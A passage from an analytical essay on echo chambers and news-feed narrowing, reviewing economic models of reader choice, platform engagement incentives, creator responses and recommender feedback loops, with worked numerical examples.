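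Unequal stakes can have the same effect as unequal beliefs. A voter who considers L and R equally likely to be better, but thinks wrongly rejecting L would do 2.3 times as much damage as wrongly rejecting R, would rank the columnists in the same order. Gentzkow and colleagues show that two outlets that cater to the two sides serve readers better than one outlet in the middle if the readers differ only in what they value. They also show that catering to readers who differ in their beliefs can leave them worse off, because some of them are mistaken.

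### How useful advice reinforces beliefs

The left-leaning columnist agrees with the voter 85% of the time. Her agreement raises his confidence in L from 70% to 82%, and her disagreement cuts it to zero. Weighted by how often each happens, these changes balance out, so before he opens the paper his expected confidence is still 70%. Yet someone who watched him for a week would mostly see him reading things he already believed.

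A second voter gives L only a 30% chance of being better and therefore reads the right-leaning columnist. If L is in fact better, the first voter reads "L" and moves to 82%. Half the time, the second voter reads "R" and moves to 18%. The two are then about 65 points apart, up from 40, although both reasoned correctly and neither columnist lied.

In *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, Suen (2004) found that a preference for like-minded advisers can polarise opinion and prolong learning, and that the bias can become permanent if information is costly. In the example, if the first voter keeps reading left-leaning columns with independent mistakes, three recommendations of L in a row raise his confidence to 82%, 90% and then 95%. A fourth column would improve his chance of voting correctly by less than three percentage points, so he may reasonably decide it isn't worth the time. If R is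 the better option, there is a one in eight chance that all three columns wrongly recommend L, and he will then stop reading while 95% sure of the wrong answer.

This argument depends on the columnist giving a recommendation without the evidence behind it. If she printed the evidence, the voter could apply his own standard to it and her leaning would no longer matter. Gentzkow and colleagues call the selection and summarising of facts "filtering", and contrast it with distortion, in which an outlet misreports or needlessly withholds what it knows. They illustrate filtering with coverage of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Only Fox News mentioned eight captured Iraqis, only the New York Times reported the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera described the civilian bodies at the hospital. A reader who wants to decide well can benefit from slanted filtering but not from distortion,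 so the adviser argument can't explain a demand for false reports.

### Limited attention

A voter who reads one column has little attention to give. *A Rational Inattention Theory of Echo Chamber* (Hu, Li and Tan, 2021) models this limit using the example of new parents. A parent plans to spoon-feed a baby but would switch to letting the baby feed itself if that were better. Initially, the parent considers each method equally likely to be better. Some experiments can only show that self-feeding is better, and others can only show that spoon-feeding is. A parent who gives attention *x* to the experiments that can reveal the better method receives the result with probability 1 − e^(−*x*).

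Suppose the parent has one unit of attention and gives it all to experiments that could overturn the plan. The parent will then learn of a contrary result 63% of the time when there is one, and the chance of choosing the wrong method falls from 50% to 18%. Splitting the attention evenly between these experiments and ones that could only confirm the plan lowers that chance only to 30%. The parent who seems biased is therefore looking for evidence of being wrong. Finding none raises the parent's confidence in spoon-feeding from 50% to 73%.

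Parents also learn from each other. Other spoon-feeders follow the same experiments and can pass on a result that this parent missed, while parents on the other side follow experiments that could only confirm spoon-feeding. An echo chamber forms when people are strongly attached to their plans. In groups of equal size and ability, it also forms when the population is large enough or attention is scarce enough. Most members drift further toward their original view, and a few reverse it completely. The separation is total only when there are two options. With more, people give most, but not all, of their attention to their own side.

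### Readers who enjoy agreement

The psychological version adds a second goal. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start from research showing that people find information that contradicts their beliefs less credible and remember it less well. Readers in their model dislike slant, but they also dislike reports that are far from what they believe:

Reader's satisfaction = value of reading − *c* × (slant)² − *k* × (report − belief)² − price

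Here *c* is the dislike of slant and *k* is the taste for confirmation. An editor who wants to please such a reader prints a weighted average:

Report = [*k* / (*c* + *k*)] × belief + [*c* / (*c* + *k*)] × data

Suppose a reader believes the city's deficit is $10 million, but the accounts show it is $40 million. If *c* and *k* are equal, the ideal article leaves the impression of a $25 million deficit. If *k* is a third of *c*, the impression is $32.5 million, and if *k* is zero, it is the true $40 million.

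Newspapers can create these impressions without lying. In one of their examples, two newspapers report the same rise in unemployment, from 6.1% to 6.3%. One uses the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and leaves out the earlier rate, while the other uses "Turnaround in Sight" and plays down the level. Readers know each newspaper's general slant before they buy it, and that slant is part of the reason they buy it.

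Competition doesn't stop newspapers from slanting toward their readers' beliefs. If all readers share a belief, a second newspaper lowers the price but prints the same slant. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, two competing papers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers, because greater difference between them lets both charge more. That last result shouldn't be applied to social media, where most feeds are free. Even in the model, one owner with two papers would cater to both sides without going past the most extreme readers.

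A reader who buys both papers can get a much more accurate picture. If the left-leaning editor leaves out facts that favour the right and the right-leaning editor leaves out facts that favour the left, the two papers together contain all the facts. This works perfectly only if the editors omit facts in similar ways, each in favour of their own side. It fails if all readers share a belief, because both papers then omit the same facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that diversity among readers matters more for accuracy than competition does, though only the few people who read both sides get the full benefit.

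### Agreement as a sign of quality

A reader who cares only about accuracy may still reward outlets for agreeing with them when they can't tell which outlets are good. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) modeled this in *Media Bias and Reputation*. Suppose the truth is either L or R, and an outlet has a 50% chance of being excellent and always right. Otherwise it is ordinary, and its evidence points the right way 80% of the time. A reader who thinks L is 70% likely expects an excellent outlet to report L 70% of the time and an honest ordinary one to report it 62% of the time. A report of L therefore raises the reader's estimate that the outlet is excellent to 53%, and a report of R lowers it to 44%.

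An editor at an ordinary outlet thus has a reason to print L when the evidence points to R. Readers who understand this will give less credit for agreement, and the process settles when agreeing no longer improves the outlet's reputation. If *p* is the reader's confidence in L and π is the accuracy of the evidence, the editor then suppresses evidence for R with probability

(2*p* − 1)(1 − π) / [*p*(1 − π) + π(1 − *p*)]

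With *p* at 0.7 and π at 0.8, that is 21%, and the outlet's accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. Readers get less accurate news even though they didn't want slant, and the outlet may lose readers too. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this kind of bias can make everyone in the market worse off. The bias shrinks when readers get independent evidence of the truth, so it should be weaker in reports on sport, weather and election results than in reports on the effects of a government stimulus.

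The model in *Optimal Echo Chambers* also begins with doubt about accuracy, but in this model selective reading helps the reader. Suppose a reader expects a deficit of $40 million, give or take $10 million. Half of all forecasters are good, with a typical error of $10 million, and half are poor, with a typical error of $100 million. If errors are normally distributed, a forecast of $60 million moves the reader's estimate to about $47 million. A forecast of $80 million moves it only to about $43 million, because that forecast probably comes from a poor forecaster. Showing this reader a wider range of forecasts can therefore slow learning. People who focus on credible reports near their own views can also end up closer in opinion than people who consider every report.

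People may also choose like-minded sources because they mistakenly trust them. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Daniel Stone in which both readers and reporters process information in a biased way, but readers think they themselves are unbiased. Readers therefore infer that reporters who share their ideology are unbiased too, and demand distorted news without realizing it. Because these readers want the truth, it is hard to say whether their motive is rational or psychological.

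### Telling the motives apart

Each of these accounts could explain why someone subscribes to a newspaper that matches their views. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to change something that matters to one kind of reader but not to another, as in the table.

| What the reader wants | Models | Appeal of a source that can only ever agree | If being right pays more | If the reader learns how accurate each source is |
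|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better decision | Calvert, Suen, Hu and colleagues | None | Preference for like-minded sources remains | Preference remains |
| Pleasant reading | Mullainathan and Shleifer | Strong | Preference weakens | Preference remains |
| Reliable information from sources of unknown quality | Gentzkow and Shapiro, *Optimal Echo Chambers* | None | Preference remains | Preference disappears |

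The first test is the clearest. A columnist who recommends L regardless of the evidence can't improve anyone's vote, so a voter who knows this and still pays for her column must enjoy it or value it for some reason other than deciding how to vote.

*Optimal Echo Chambers* reviews experiments that give some support to both sides. In one, people who could look at only a few sources chose more information that supported their views, as the accounts based on limited attention or uncertain quality predict. Another study found that partisans sincerely believe their opponents are less well informed. But in an experiment on political facts, participants who knew how reliable each message was still changed their minds more slowly than correct reasoning would require. Doubt about the source can't explain this, so it is evidence of a psychological bias in learning, though not necessarily of a preference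 for agreeable news.

The psychological version is more plausible in politics because a single vote matters so little. A partisan who reads only scandals about the other party loses almost nothing personally, but everyone else suffers if enough people do the same. The adviser model is more convincing for decisions such as how to feed a baby, where the reader bears the consequences of being wrong.

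### What people clicked when popularity was visible

D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, compared the effect of political stance with other influences on which news article people choose. They recruited 370 Americans, with quotas for party and gender, and gave each four tasks on climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. In each task, participants stated their own position and then picked one of ten articles about the same event. The ten included two from each of five political categories, ranging from extreme left to extreme right. Participants saw each article's headline and a label of left, centre or right, but not the outlet's name.

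The researchers put the articles in random order. In March 2026, 166 people chose articles without seeing popularity figures. In September, another 204 people chose after the researchers had randomly assigned likes and shares to the articles and displayed them. The researchers entered the 1,480 choices from both groups into a model that gives each article a score for stance, position in the list and displayed popularity, and converts the scores into click probabilities.

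Popularity, stance and position each improved the model's fit across the full data. Popularity mattered on every topic, but stance had no statistically significant effect for immigration, and position had none for climate change. In September, the articles with the fewest likes received 7.2% of clicks and those with the most received 21%. The bottom position received 7.8% and the top position 17.8%. Popularity alone predicted new clicks better than either stance or position alone.

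This is good evidence that likes and position cause clicks, because the researchers randomised both, but it is weaker evidence about belief. The stance part of the model has 20 numbers to estimate, compared with one for popularity, which makes it harder to predict well from the 816 choices made in September. A general liking for centrist articles would also affect the stance estimates, so a significant result doesn't show that people preferred their own side. The researchers also hid the outlets' names, which removed much of what a reader would need to choose a trusted adviser, and stretched the popularity figures to make the differences more obvious.

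Even so, none of the models above predicted that popularity would be the strongest of the three. Popularity could be a sign of quality, so readers who are unsure about accuracy may rely on it instead of on agreement with their own beliefs. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood in which displayed endorsements reduced partisan selection to the level of chance. If endorsements can remove the preference for like-minded news, that preference can't be very strong, at least for single articles.

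### Readers of one newspaper

A much larger study is more direct evidence against confirmation bias. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) followed 119,913 registered readers of a major European newspaper over 40 weeks in the late 2010s. Editors chose nearly everything on the site, and all readers saw the same selection apart from one personalised box near the bottom of the homepage. They used language models to score 62,801 articles for hostile "us versus them" language and for their stance on the economy, globalisation and the environment.

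Readers choose what to click, so a simple comparison would confuse the effects of articles with the habits of their readers. Yan and Miller instead used weekly changes in what the editors published. For example, if the economics desk ran more right-leaning articles one week, people who had always read a lot of economics came across more of them than other readers did, for reasons unrelated to any change in their tastes.

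An extra click on a more hostile article raised weekly reading time by about 12% but did not lead to more subscriptions. Around a federal election, an extra click on such an article reduced the chance of subscribing that week by 1.6 percentage points. That drop is larger than the average weekly subscription rate of 0.63%, so the estimate must describe the particular readers whom the election drew to these articles, not the typical reader.

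If people wanted their beliefs confirmed, these effects should have depended on readers' politics. They did not vary detectably with how people voted in the reader's area, or with the leaning of the reader's earlier articles as scored by either of two language models. The test could only have detected differences about as large as the main effect, so it could have missed a moderate confirmation bias.

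The more informative test measured how readers responded when the editors published more articles from the side opposite to a reader's earlier leaning. On all three issues, the share of opposing articles in what people read rose by at least as much as the supply. They did not read less from their own side. Yan and Miller interpret this as a demand for balance.

That interpretation is too strong because it depends on defining confirmation bias as screening out opposing articles almost entirely. A reader who is twice as likely to click on an article they agree with as on an opposing one would also read more opposing articles when the editors supplied more. The increase was concentrated among people whose reading was already balanced, so it is unclear how one-sided readers behave. Everyone in the data had also chosen a newspaper known for covering both sides. The study is strong evidence against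 the idea that most of these readers refuse to read the other side, but it provides little evidence about why someone picks a partisan outlet.

These results are compatible with the older finding, reported by Gentzkow and colleagues, that people tend to choose media that match their views. A person can prefer sources they agree with and still click on many others. Such preferences would greatly narrow what a person sees only if they were much stronger than either 2026 study suggests, or if something amplified them.

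### How this differs from the Crawford–Sobel view

This view attributes the selection to what people already believe. A Crawford–Sobel reader listens to a columnist who shares his aims, but the referendum voter ignores her because her recommendation isn't strong enough to outweigh his existing beliefs. Two people with the same aims and different beliefs should therefore choose different columnists under this view and the same one under Crawford and Sobel's.

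The two views also differ on what happens when someone changes their mind. If new evidence lowers the voter's confidence in L from 70% to 40%, the right-leaning columnist becomes more useful to him, and he should switch to her. A Crawford–Sobel reader whose aims have not changed should keep reading the same columnist. Researchers could test this by following the same people through a large political surprise, as long as they measured aims and beliefs separately.

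Exposing people to distant sources is another way to test this view. A Crawford–Sobel reader ignores a distant enough columnist, however much she writes. The referendum voter believes the right-leaning columnist, so her recommendation of R lowers his confidence in L, but it takes two such columns to change his vote. An experiment that briefly adds opposing posts to a feed and records only votes could miss this effect, so it should also measure how confident people are.

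Under both views, however, people would choose a similar mix without ranking. Comparing ranked and unranked feeds can therefore show how much narrowing comes from users' own choices, but not which of these motives explains those choices.

The remedies differ more. If the problem is that sources and readers have conflicting aims, readers need proof, or sources whose interests match their own. If the problem is that a columnist gives only a recommendation, the columnist can help by publishing the evidence or by writing that R is 60% likely to be better. If readers can't judge quality, records of which forecasters were right should make them rely less on whether a source agrees with them. These remedies would do little for readers who simply enjoy being agreed with.

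Adding opposing views to everyone's feed is a risky remedy under several of these models. Mullainathan and Shleifer warn that a new outlet on one side may push its rivals further toward the other. In Hu and colleagues' model, a platform that merges both sides into a single source breaks up echo chambers. But people then have more acquaintances to learn from and give less attention to original reporting, so they may end up no better informed.

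## The view that the platform's objective does the narrowing

If users' preferences fully explained the narrowing, a ranked feed would give people much the same mix they would pick at a newsstand. Critics of the platforms expect a difference, because the company earns money when people keep looking at the feed, whether or not they learn anything about the city budget. The company's recommender resembles a columnist in Crawford and Sobel's model, since the company knows things the user doesn't and has somewhat different aims. But it differs from her in ways that change what users see and how much they can learn.

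### A sender that does not care about the tax rise

The columnist always wants a tax rise slightly larger than the right one. Because the rise she wants still depends on the right one, readers can partly believe her. A company that sells advertising, by contrast, wants the user to keep scrolling whether the city is rich or bankrupt. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk conveys nothing when the receiver has two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one. For the same reason, a user learns nothing from a notification that says "you'll love this" if every post gets one.

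Users can still believe a comparison between posts. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a buyer can believe a seller's comparison of two goods, and an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer also gains. If each good, and keeping the money, is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the buyer, the buyer's expected payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.722. Similarly, if a recommender is comparing two posts and the user's alternative is closing the app, it has no reason to lie about which post the user would prefer. Any narrowness in such a feed would come from the user's own taste.

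This only works if both posts earn the same each time someone opens them. Suppose post B carries more advertising and earns 20% more per open than post A. If users followed both recommendations equally readily, the platform would recommend B every time. In one equilibrium, it recommends A only when A is worth at least 4.3 times as much to the user as B. Users are then more likely to follow a recommendation of A, which offsets its lower revenue per open, so both recommendations earn the same on average. B gets 88% of the recommendations, although each post is better for the user half the time.

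### A policy set in advance

That calculation assumes that the platform decides case by case what to recommend. A ranking formula is more like a rule that the company fixes before it knows which posts it will rank. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied such rules in 2011 as Bayesian persuasion. In their model, a sender commits to a policy for what to reveal and can't depart from it after learning the facts, and the receiver knows the policy.

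If the platform can commit to a recommendation rule, the feed in the two-post example becomes much less lopsided. The most profitable rule recommends A whenever A is worth at least 1.2 times as much as B, so B gets 58% of the recommendations instead of 88%. The platform earns about 11% more, and the user is better off too because the recommendations are more informative.

A platform can also commit to a rule that misleads people as much as they will tolerate. In an adaptation of one of Wolitzky's examples, a platform has a short video that earns it 1 and a long one that earns it 2. Only one of them suits the user, who can't tell which. The user gains 1/3 from watching the right video and loses 1 from watching the wrong one, so the user watches only when at least 75% sure. The platform's best rule is to recommend the long video whenever it is right and a third of the time when it is wrong.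 A recommendation of the long video is then right exactly 75% of the time, so the user follows it, and the platform earns 5/3 on average. Honest recommendations would earn it 3/2. Without commitment it can earn at most 1, because the user knows it is always tempted to recommend the long video.

Real platforms fall between these cases. X publishes its weights but can change them at any time, and few users are likely to know what they are.

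### Selecting what other people wrote

A recommender only selects which posts reach the reader, which is close to what Gentzkow and colleagues call filtering. It doesn't write the posts, so it can't overstate how large a tax rise should be. The people who write them may do so, and the reader still has to judge each writer's aims.

If a columnist has the city's accounts and doesn't print them, readers can guess why and protect themselves against the omission. But a feed shows 35 posts out of hundreds of millions, and if none of them is about the deficit, that probably means only that the model predicted few clicks. A recommender can therefore leave out a whole subject without making anyone suspicious or showing anyone a false statement.

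### Rationing useful information

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) makes a strong case against the platforms because its model rests on assumptions that favor users. They are rational, nobody lies to them, and they can leave whenever they like. A user comes to the platform for information that will help her make a decision. Her time is valuable, and she can absorb information only at a limited rate. The platform knows exactly what she wants, controls everything she sees and earns money from her attention. She would leave satisfied if it showed her the most useful item first, but she wouldn't come at all if it never showed her anything useful.

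Hébert and Zhong's 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* has a numerical example, which can be told as a choice between two laptops. The user thinks each is equally likely to suit her. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, and an hour of looking costs her 2. Most of what she sees is irrelevant, but now and then a useful item arrives that points to the right laptop with probability *p*. Such an item removes H(½) − H(*p*) of her uncertainty, where H is entropy, here with natural logarithms. Because her attention is limited, the average wait for a useful item, in hours, has to be at least that amount. Precise items must therefore be rare, and

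User's net gain = (2*p* − 1) − 2 × [H(½) − H(*p*)]

| Feed | Chance that the useful item is right | Average wait | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own choice | 73.1% | 6.7 minutes | 0.24 |
| Rarer, more precise items | 91.6% | 24.3 minutes | 0.02 |
| The platform's best design | 92.4% | 25.4 minutes | 0 |

Under the platform's best design, she spends almost four times as long as she would like and does no better than if she had tossed a coin at the start. She stays because, until the useful item arrives, her belief is still at 50% and the expected wait is as long as it was when she opened the app, so continuing is as worthwhile as starting was.

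The platform has to avoid items that are only somewhat useful. A review that made the user 80% sure would give her less to gain from waiting longer, so she would leave. An item that made her more uncertain than at the start would make her more willing to stay, but the platform would then be tempted to make her wait even longer. The best policy therefore keeps her exactly as uncertain as she was at the start until a decisive item arrives. She never has to rely on a promise of better treatment later, so the platform gains nothing from being able to commit to a policy in advance. Hébert and Zhong connect this policy with sensational articles, which should change a reader's mind either a lot or not at all.

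They find that engagement maximisation leads to "more extreme" beliefs, meaning that the user becomes more certain. She leaves 92% sure instead of 73% sure, and because the information is unbiased, she is also right 92% of the time. If two users with the same needs follow such feeds independently, they choose different laptops 14% of the time, compared with 39% if each had designed her own feed. The model explains why people might spend too long on a subject and become very sure about it, but not why they would become sure of opposite things.

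### Narrow or broad, depending on what pays

In this model, the kind of attention that earns money determines whether the feed is narrow. Suppose a second subject, such as celebrity news, is irrelevant to the user's choice of laptop. If the platform earns the same from all attention, it shows nothing about celebrities. An item about them would take as much of her attention as one about laptops but give her no reason to stay, so the platform earns more by showing more about laptops. Hébert and Zhong call this feed narrow but deep and compare it to a "rabbit hole".

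If the platform earns money only from attention to irrelevant material, such as sponsored posts, its most profitable feed is broad but noisy. The feed includes exactly the information about laptops that she would have chosen, mixed with so much irrelevant material that using the platform is barely worthwhile. Her topic entropy would be higher than if she had chosen the feed herself, though nobody would call this an improvement. Both results assume that entropy measures the effort of processing information and that the two subjects are unrelated.

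The narrow case is weaker evidence of narrowing than it sounds. A user who cares only about laptops would also have picked a feed with nothing about celebrities, so the platform has made her learn more about one subject without reducing the number of subjects she sees. Hébert and Zhong do suggest that platforms will cover fewer topics than users would like, but they reach this by interpreting rare, precise items as in-depth coverage of a few topics and frequent, vague ones as light coverage of many. That interpretation is reasonable, but their proofs are about depth rather than the number of topics.

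The user's loss also depends on the platform being able to change her mind in one jump. If each item can add only a little evidence, her confidence rises gradually and she leaves when it reaches 73%. With two possible states of the world, she then gets exactly the outcome she would have chosen. The model fits buying a laptop after reading one brilliant review much better than it fits forming a view of a government over several years.

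The prediction of extreme beliefs also depends on limited attention. According to Hébert and Zhong, in models without such a limit, including *Attention Capture* (2022), the decisive item reveals the whole truth. The laptop buyer would then wait half an hour on average and leave certain, but she would have gained nothing overall. Given the choice, she would have learned the same thing immediately. The platform would still waste her time, but it wouldn't change what she ends up believing, so wasted time is a more robust prediction than extreme beliefs.

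The model also assumes that the platform has no competitors. If another site offered the feed in the first row of the table and switching were easy, the platform would have to offer the user at least 0.24 to keep her. The user would also do better if the platform could charge for its information, because it would then supply what she values most. A real platform doesn't know each user's preferences perfectly or control everything she learns, so zero gain is best understood as the limit that a very well-informed monopolist would approach.

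### When separating people pays

In Hébert and Zhong's model, each user interacts only with the platform. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, study what happens when users react to each other, and their platform has a direct reason to keep users with opposing views apart. A user who receives an article with a left-wing or right-wing message can share it, ignore it or dislike it, which includes calling it out in a comment. Users benefit from sharing truthful articles and having others reshare them. They are worse off when they share misinformation and when other people dislike what they shared. Everyone can see how reliable an article looks, but not whether it is true. The platform decides who sees whose posts, and it wants as many shares as possible.

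One of their examples shows why separation can pay. Half of 1,000 users think there is a 75% chance that the right-wing position is correct, and the other half think there is a 25% chance. An article supports the right-wing position, and before anyone considers its message, there is a one in three chance that it is truthful. Truthful articles always support the correct position, while misinformation supports either side equally often. After seeing the message, right-wing users think the article is 43% likely to be truthful and left-wing users 20%. The payoff from sharing is

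(2 × belief that it is truthful − 1) + (further shares − dislikes) / 2,000

If the platform shows the article only to the right-wing half, each of them can expect about 500 further shares. The payoff from sharing is −0.14 + 0.25, or 0.11, so they all share it. If everyone sees the article, the left-wing half dislike it, the 500 dislikes cancel the 500 shares, and the payoff falls to −0.14, so right-wing users don't share it. The platform therefore gets 500 shares instead of none by hiding the article from left-wing users.

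Now suppose the article has an even chance of being truthful. Left-wing users then think it is 33% likely to be truthful, and if everyone else shares it, their payoff is −0.33 + 0.50, or 0.17. They share it too, so a mixed network produces 1,000 shares and a divided one only 500.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in their model. For articles below some level of reliability, the most profitable network has two groups with no links between them. For articles above that level, the most profitable network connects everyone. The most left-wing user therefore sees every left-wing article but only the more reliable right-wing ones. The cut-off rises when society is more polarised or the subject is more divisive, so the platform hides more articles from the people who would object to them.

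Users don't choose their group in this model, so the platform does the narrowing. But the platform has a reason to separate them only because they already hold different beliefs and care how others react. If users didn't mind dislikes in the example with the doubtful article, right-wing users would share it in a mixed network too, and the platform would get 500 shares whether or not it separated users.

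Their definition of engagement is their most important assumption. Only shares count, and a critical comment is a loss because it discourages sharing. X's formula rewards replies heavily and doesn't distinguish friendly ones from hostile ones. A company that counts arguments as engagement could get more of it by showing the article to people who hate it. Seeking engagement might therefore produce an echo chamber on one platform and hostile arguments on another.

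The result also depends on the platform identifying users' politics accurately. With cruder information, the platform usually still favours like-minded groups but may leave some links between them. Users must also understand how the network works, since right-wing users share the doubtful article only because they expect no critics to see it. People who don't know who will see their posts might be more careful.

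Breaking up the groups doesn't always help. Suppose moderators remove 40% of false articles. Users then have good reason to trust the remaining articles more, and the platform can gain by showing them to everyone. The average false article, counting those that moderators remove, now reaches 60% of users instead of half. Acemoglu and colleagues find that limiting how far a platform may separate people can reduce misinformation when articles are unreliable, but they advise against such a limit when articles are reliable. If their account is right, researchers should find that it is mainly doubtful political material that stays among like-minded users, while well-sourced news crosses between the groups.

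### Changing the weights but not the users

A platform can change its ranking formula overnight, while users' tastes presumably change more slowly. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models a change in the formula. Each click moves an article up the ranking by 1 point, and a click followed by a like or share moves it up by 1 + η, where η is the extra weight the platform puts on these reactions. People with more extreme views are more likely to react.

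Suppose, using invented percentages, that 5% of the people who click on a moderate article like or share it, and 20% of those who click on an extreme article do. If η is zero, every click is worth 1 point. If η is 20, a click on the moderate article is worth 2 points on average and a click on the extreme one 5, so the extreme article ranks higher even with half as many clicks. Germano and colleagues find that a larger η raises engagement, misinformation and polarisation together. This happens even when everyone sees the same ranking, and separate rankings for the left and the right add to the polarisation.

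They also studied a real update, Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions", which gave more weight to certain interactions. Using survey data from Italy and the United States, they compared Facebook users, and people who formed their opinions through the internet, with other people before and after the update. Ideological extremism and hostility between political camps rose more among people more exposed to the update. This is suggestive, but people choose whether to use Facebook, and anything else that affected internet users differently around 2018 could have produced the same pattern. The surveys also measured attitudes, so they don't show whether anyone's information diet became narrower.

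### Do platforms profit from variety?

Defenders of the platforms can reply that bored users leave, so a company that wants attention has to offer variety. X's formula gave the football clip 0.117 points and the budget post about 0.040. Suppose each further football post in the same session scores 4% less than the one before. The 28th would then score less than the budget post, leaving eight of the 35 places for other subjects. If each scored 10% less, only 11 football posts would be shown.

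This is a good argument against the idea that maximising engagement always leads to a feed about one thing. But it requires the ranking to account for boredom, and a system that scores each post separately would miss it. Boredom that makes someone skip the next clip is easy to detect. If boredom makes people delete the app three months later, a model trained on tonight's clicks won't capture that link, but one trained on return visits might.

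Hébert and Zhong's 2022 paper models users who become less willing to spend more time the longer they stay. Under some symmetry assumptions, the platform makes its useful items less precise as the session goes on, because tired users won't wait for very good ones. So fatigue doesn't necessarily lead to a broader feed.

Variety can also reduce use of a platform. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economics of online news, describes an experiment with 8 million social media users in India, in which Aarushi Kalra replaced algorithmic ranking with random posts. Use of the platform fell by 35%, a loss that a company that depends on advertising will not choose. But random posts are an extreme kind of variety, and the result doesn't show how a moderately broader ranking would affect use.

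How a company earns its money may matter more. Capozza and colleagues cite a model in which a platform funded only by advertising may supply harmful content whenever it raises engagement. In the same model, a platform funded by subscriptions has less reason to do so, because its users must decide whether to renew. This fits what Yan and Miller found at a European newspaper, where hostile articles increased reading time but not subscriptions. But a subscription business has a reason to offer variety only if its subscribers value it. Subscription newspapers also find many of their new readers through social media, where the platform's ranking determines which of their articles people see.

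### What creators learn to make

The models so far mostly treat the supply of posts as fixed. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on feeds has paid too little attention to how that supply changes. Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post notice which ones spread and make more like them. A city reporter whose budget posts reach nobody may stop writing about budgets, and then even a reader who would have loved those posts can't find them.

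Creators don't always respond by making worse things. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Jagadeesan, Immorlica and Lucier (2024) modelled creators who compete for recommendations by investing in quality, in tricks that raise engagement, or in both. Tricks and quality rise together, perhaps because people tolerate a misleading headline more if the video is good. Making the tricks harder to use can therefore lower quality too. They also show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, because creators put effort into tricks that don't benefit users. The Indian users who left when their feed became random don't contradict this result, because creators were still making posts for a ranked feed.

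A platform may also decide who gets to be a creator. *Algorithmic attention and content creation on social media platforms* models a platform that gives some creators more exposure than their work currently deserves, to encourage them to work harder. As a result, some viewers see things that aren't worth their time. Encouraging the least able creators would take too much attention, so the platform doesn't recommend them at all. This could raise average quality, but it also removes creators from what viewers see, regardless of what those creators cover.

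The evidence that creators respond to such incentives is stronger than most of the evidence on users, because researchers have assigned the incentives directly. Capozza and colleagues review several of these experiments. A Kenyan news outlet paid journalists either by the click or by the article. Those paid by the click wrote less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories, and used less positive language. In another experiment, German journalists wrote more negative and emotional headlines when they were financially rewarded for attracting attention. Readers gave more attention to attention-grabbing headlines but learned less. American freelancers summarising scientific studies wrote less informative summaries when they had an incentive to attract attention, and those summaries got more clicks.

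In these experiments, people changed their work when someone paid them directly for attention. A ranking usually rewards people less directly, by sending them readers. On Yandex News, Russia's largest news aggregator, a day in the top five blocks brought an outlet nearly 380,000 extra visitors. After a law made aggregators less likely to feature independent outlets, the outlets that lost their place began to write longer articles with longer titles, which were less suited to the aggregator's algorithm. This change shows that the outlets had been writing partly for the ranking.

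The Kenyan experiment comes closest to showing that ranking narrows the range of available content, since local news lost ground to national attractions. The German and American experiments show a change in tone and information, which could happen without any loss of topics or viewpoints. None of the experiments measured the full range of content on a platform. Creators may also respond to ranking by finding a niche. A recommender that can find 5,000 people who care about medieval locks may keep someone making videos about them. It is therefore plausible that ranking reduces what is available to everyone in expensive local reporting, but much less certain that it does so in hobbies.

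Experiments on individual users would miss narrowing that occurs because creators adapt their posts to the ranking. If researchers give a few thousand people a chronological feed, those people still choose among posts that creators made for the ranked one. They could then see as narrow a range of posts as people who kept the ranked feed, even if the ranking had narrowed the range for both groups.

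## The view that choice and ranking narrow each other

The feedback-loop explanation requires only that the ranking learns from click records, which look the same for a user who dislikes budget posts and one who has never seen any. It can hold even if users have broad tastes and the company gains nothing from narrowing the feed.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this problem exposure bias, a form of statistical selection bias. They list other forms, such as the extra clicks that posts get from their position or popularity. Each round of reactions becomes training data for the next, so small distortions can compound.

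### How 60/40 becomes 98/2

Suppose a user always opens 60% of the posts they see about topic A and 40% of those about topic B. The first feed has 50 posts on each topic. The user opens 30 about A and 20 about B, so A gets 60% of the clicks. If the system fills the next feed in proportion to those clicks, it shows 60 posts about A and 40 about B. The user then opens 36 about A and 16 about B, and A's share of the clicks rises to 69%.

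Each round multiplies the odds of seeing A rather than B by 0.6/0.4, so the odds grow by half:

Odds of A after *n* rounds = 1.5ⁿ

A takes up 88% of the feed after five rounds and 98% after ten. The user still likes B as much as at the start. B gets few clicks mainly because the feed contains few posts about it, but the system treats the missing clicks as a lack of interest.

A weaker preference only delays this. With click rates of 51% and 49%, A takes 50 rounds to reach 88% of the feed and 100 to reach 98%. If the rates are equal, the feed tends to keep its starting mix, so someone whose first feed was 80% A would keep getting about 80% A. If real feeds work like this, they should get narrower the longer people use them, and people with mild preferences should eventually have feeds about as narrow as those of people with strong ones.

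Meanwhile, the user's clicks rise from 50 per 100 posts to almost 60, so the ranking would seem to be improving by the company's own figures.

The obvious fix is to divide each topic's clicks by its impressions, the number of times its posts appeared. This gives click rates of 60% and 40% however lopsided the feed has become. If the system fills the feed in proportion to those rates, exposure stays at 60/40. But a system with the same accurate rates can also produce the narrowest possible feed by always showing the topic with the higher rate.

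| How the system fills the next feed | A's share after one round | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the last round's clicks | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| In proportion to all clicks so far | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| In proportion to clicks per impression | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the topic with the most clicks per impression | 100% | 100% | 100% |

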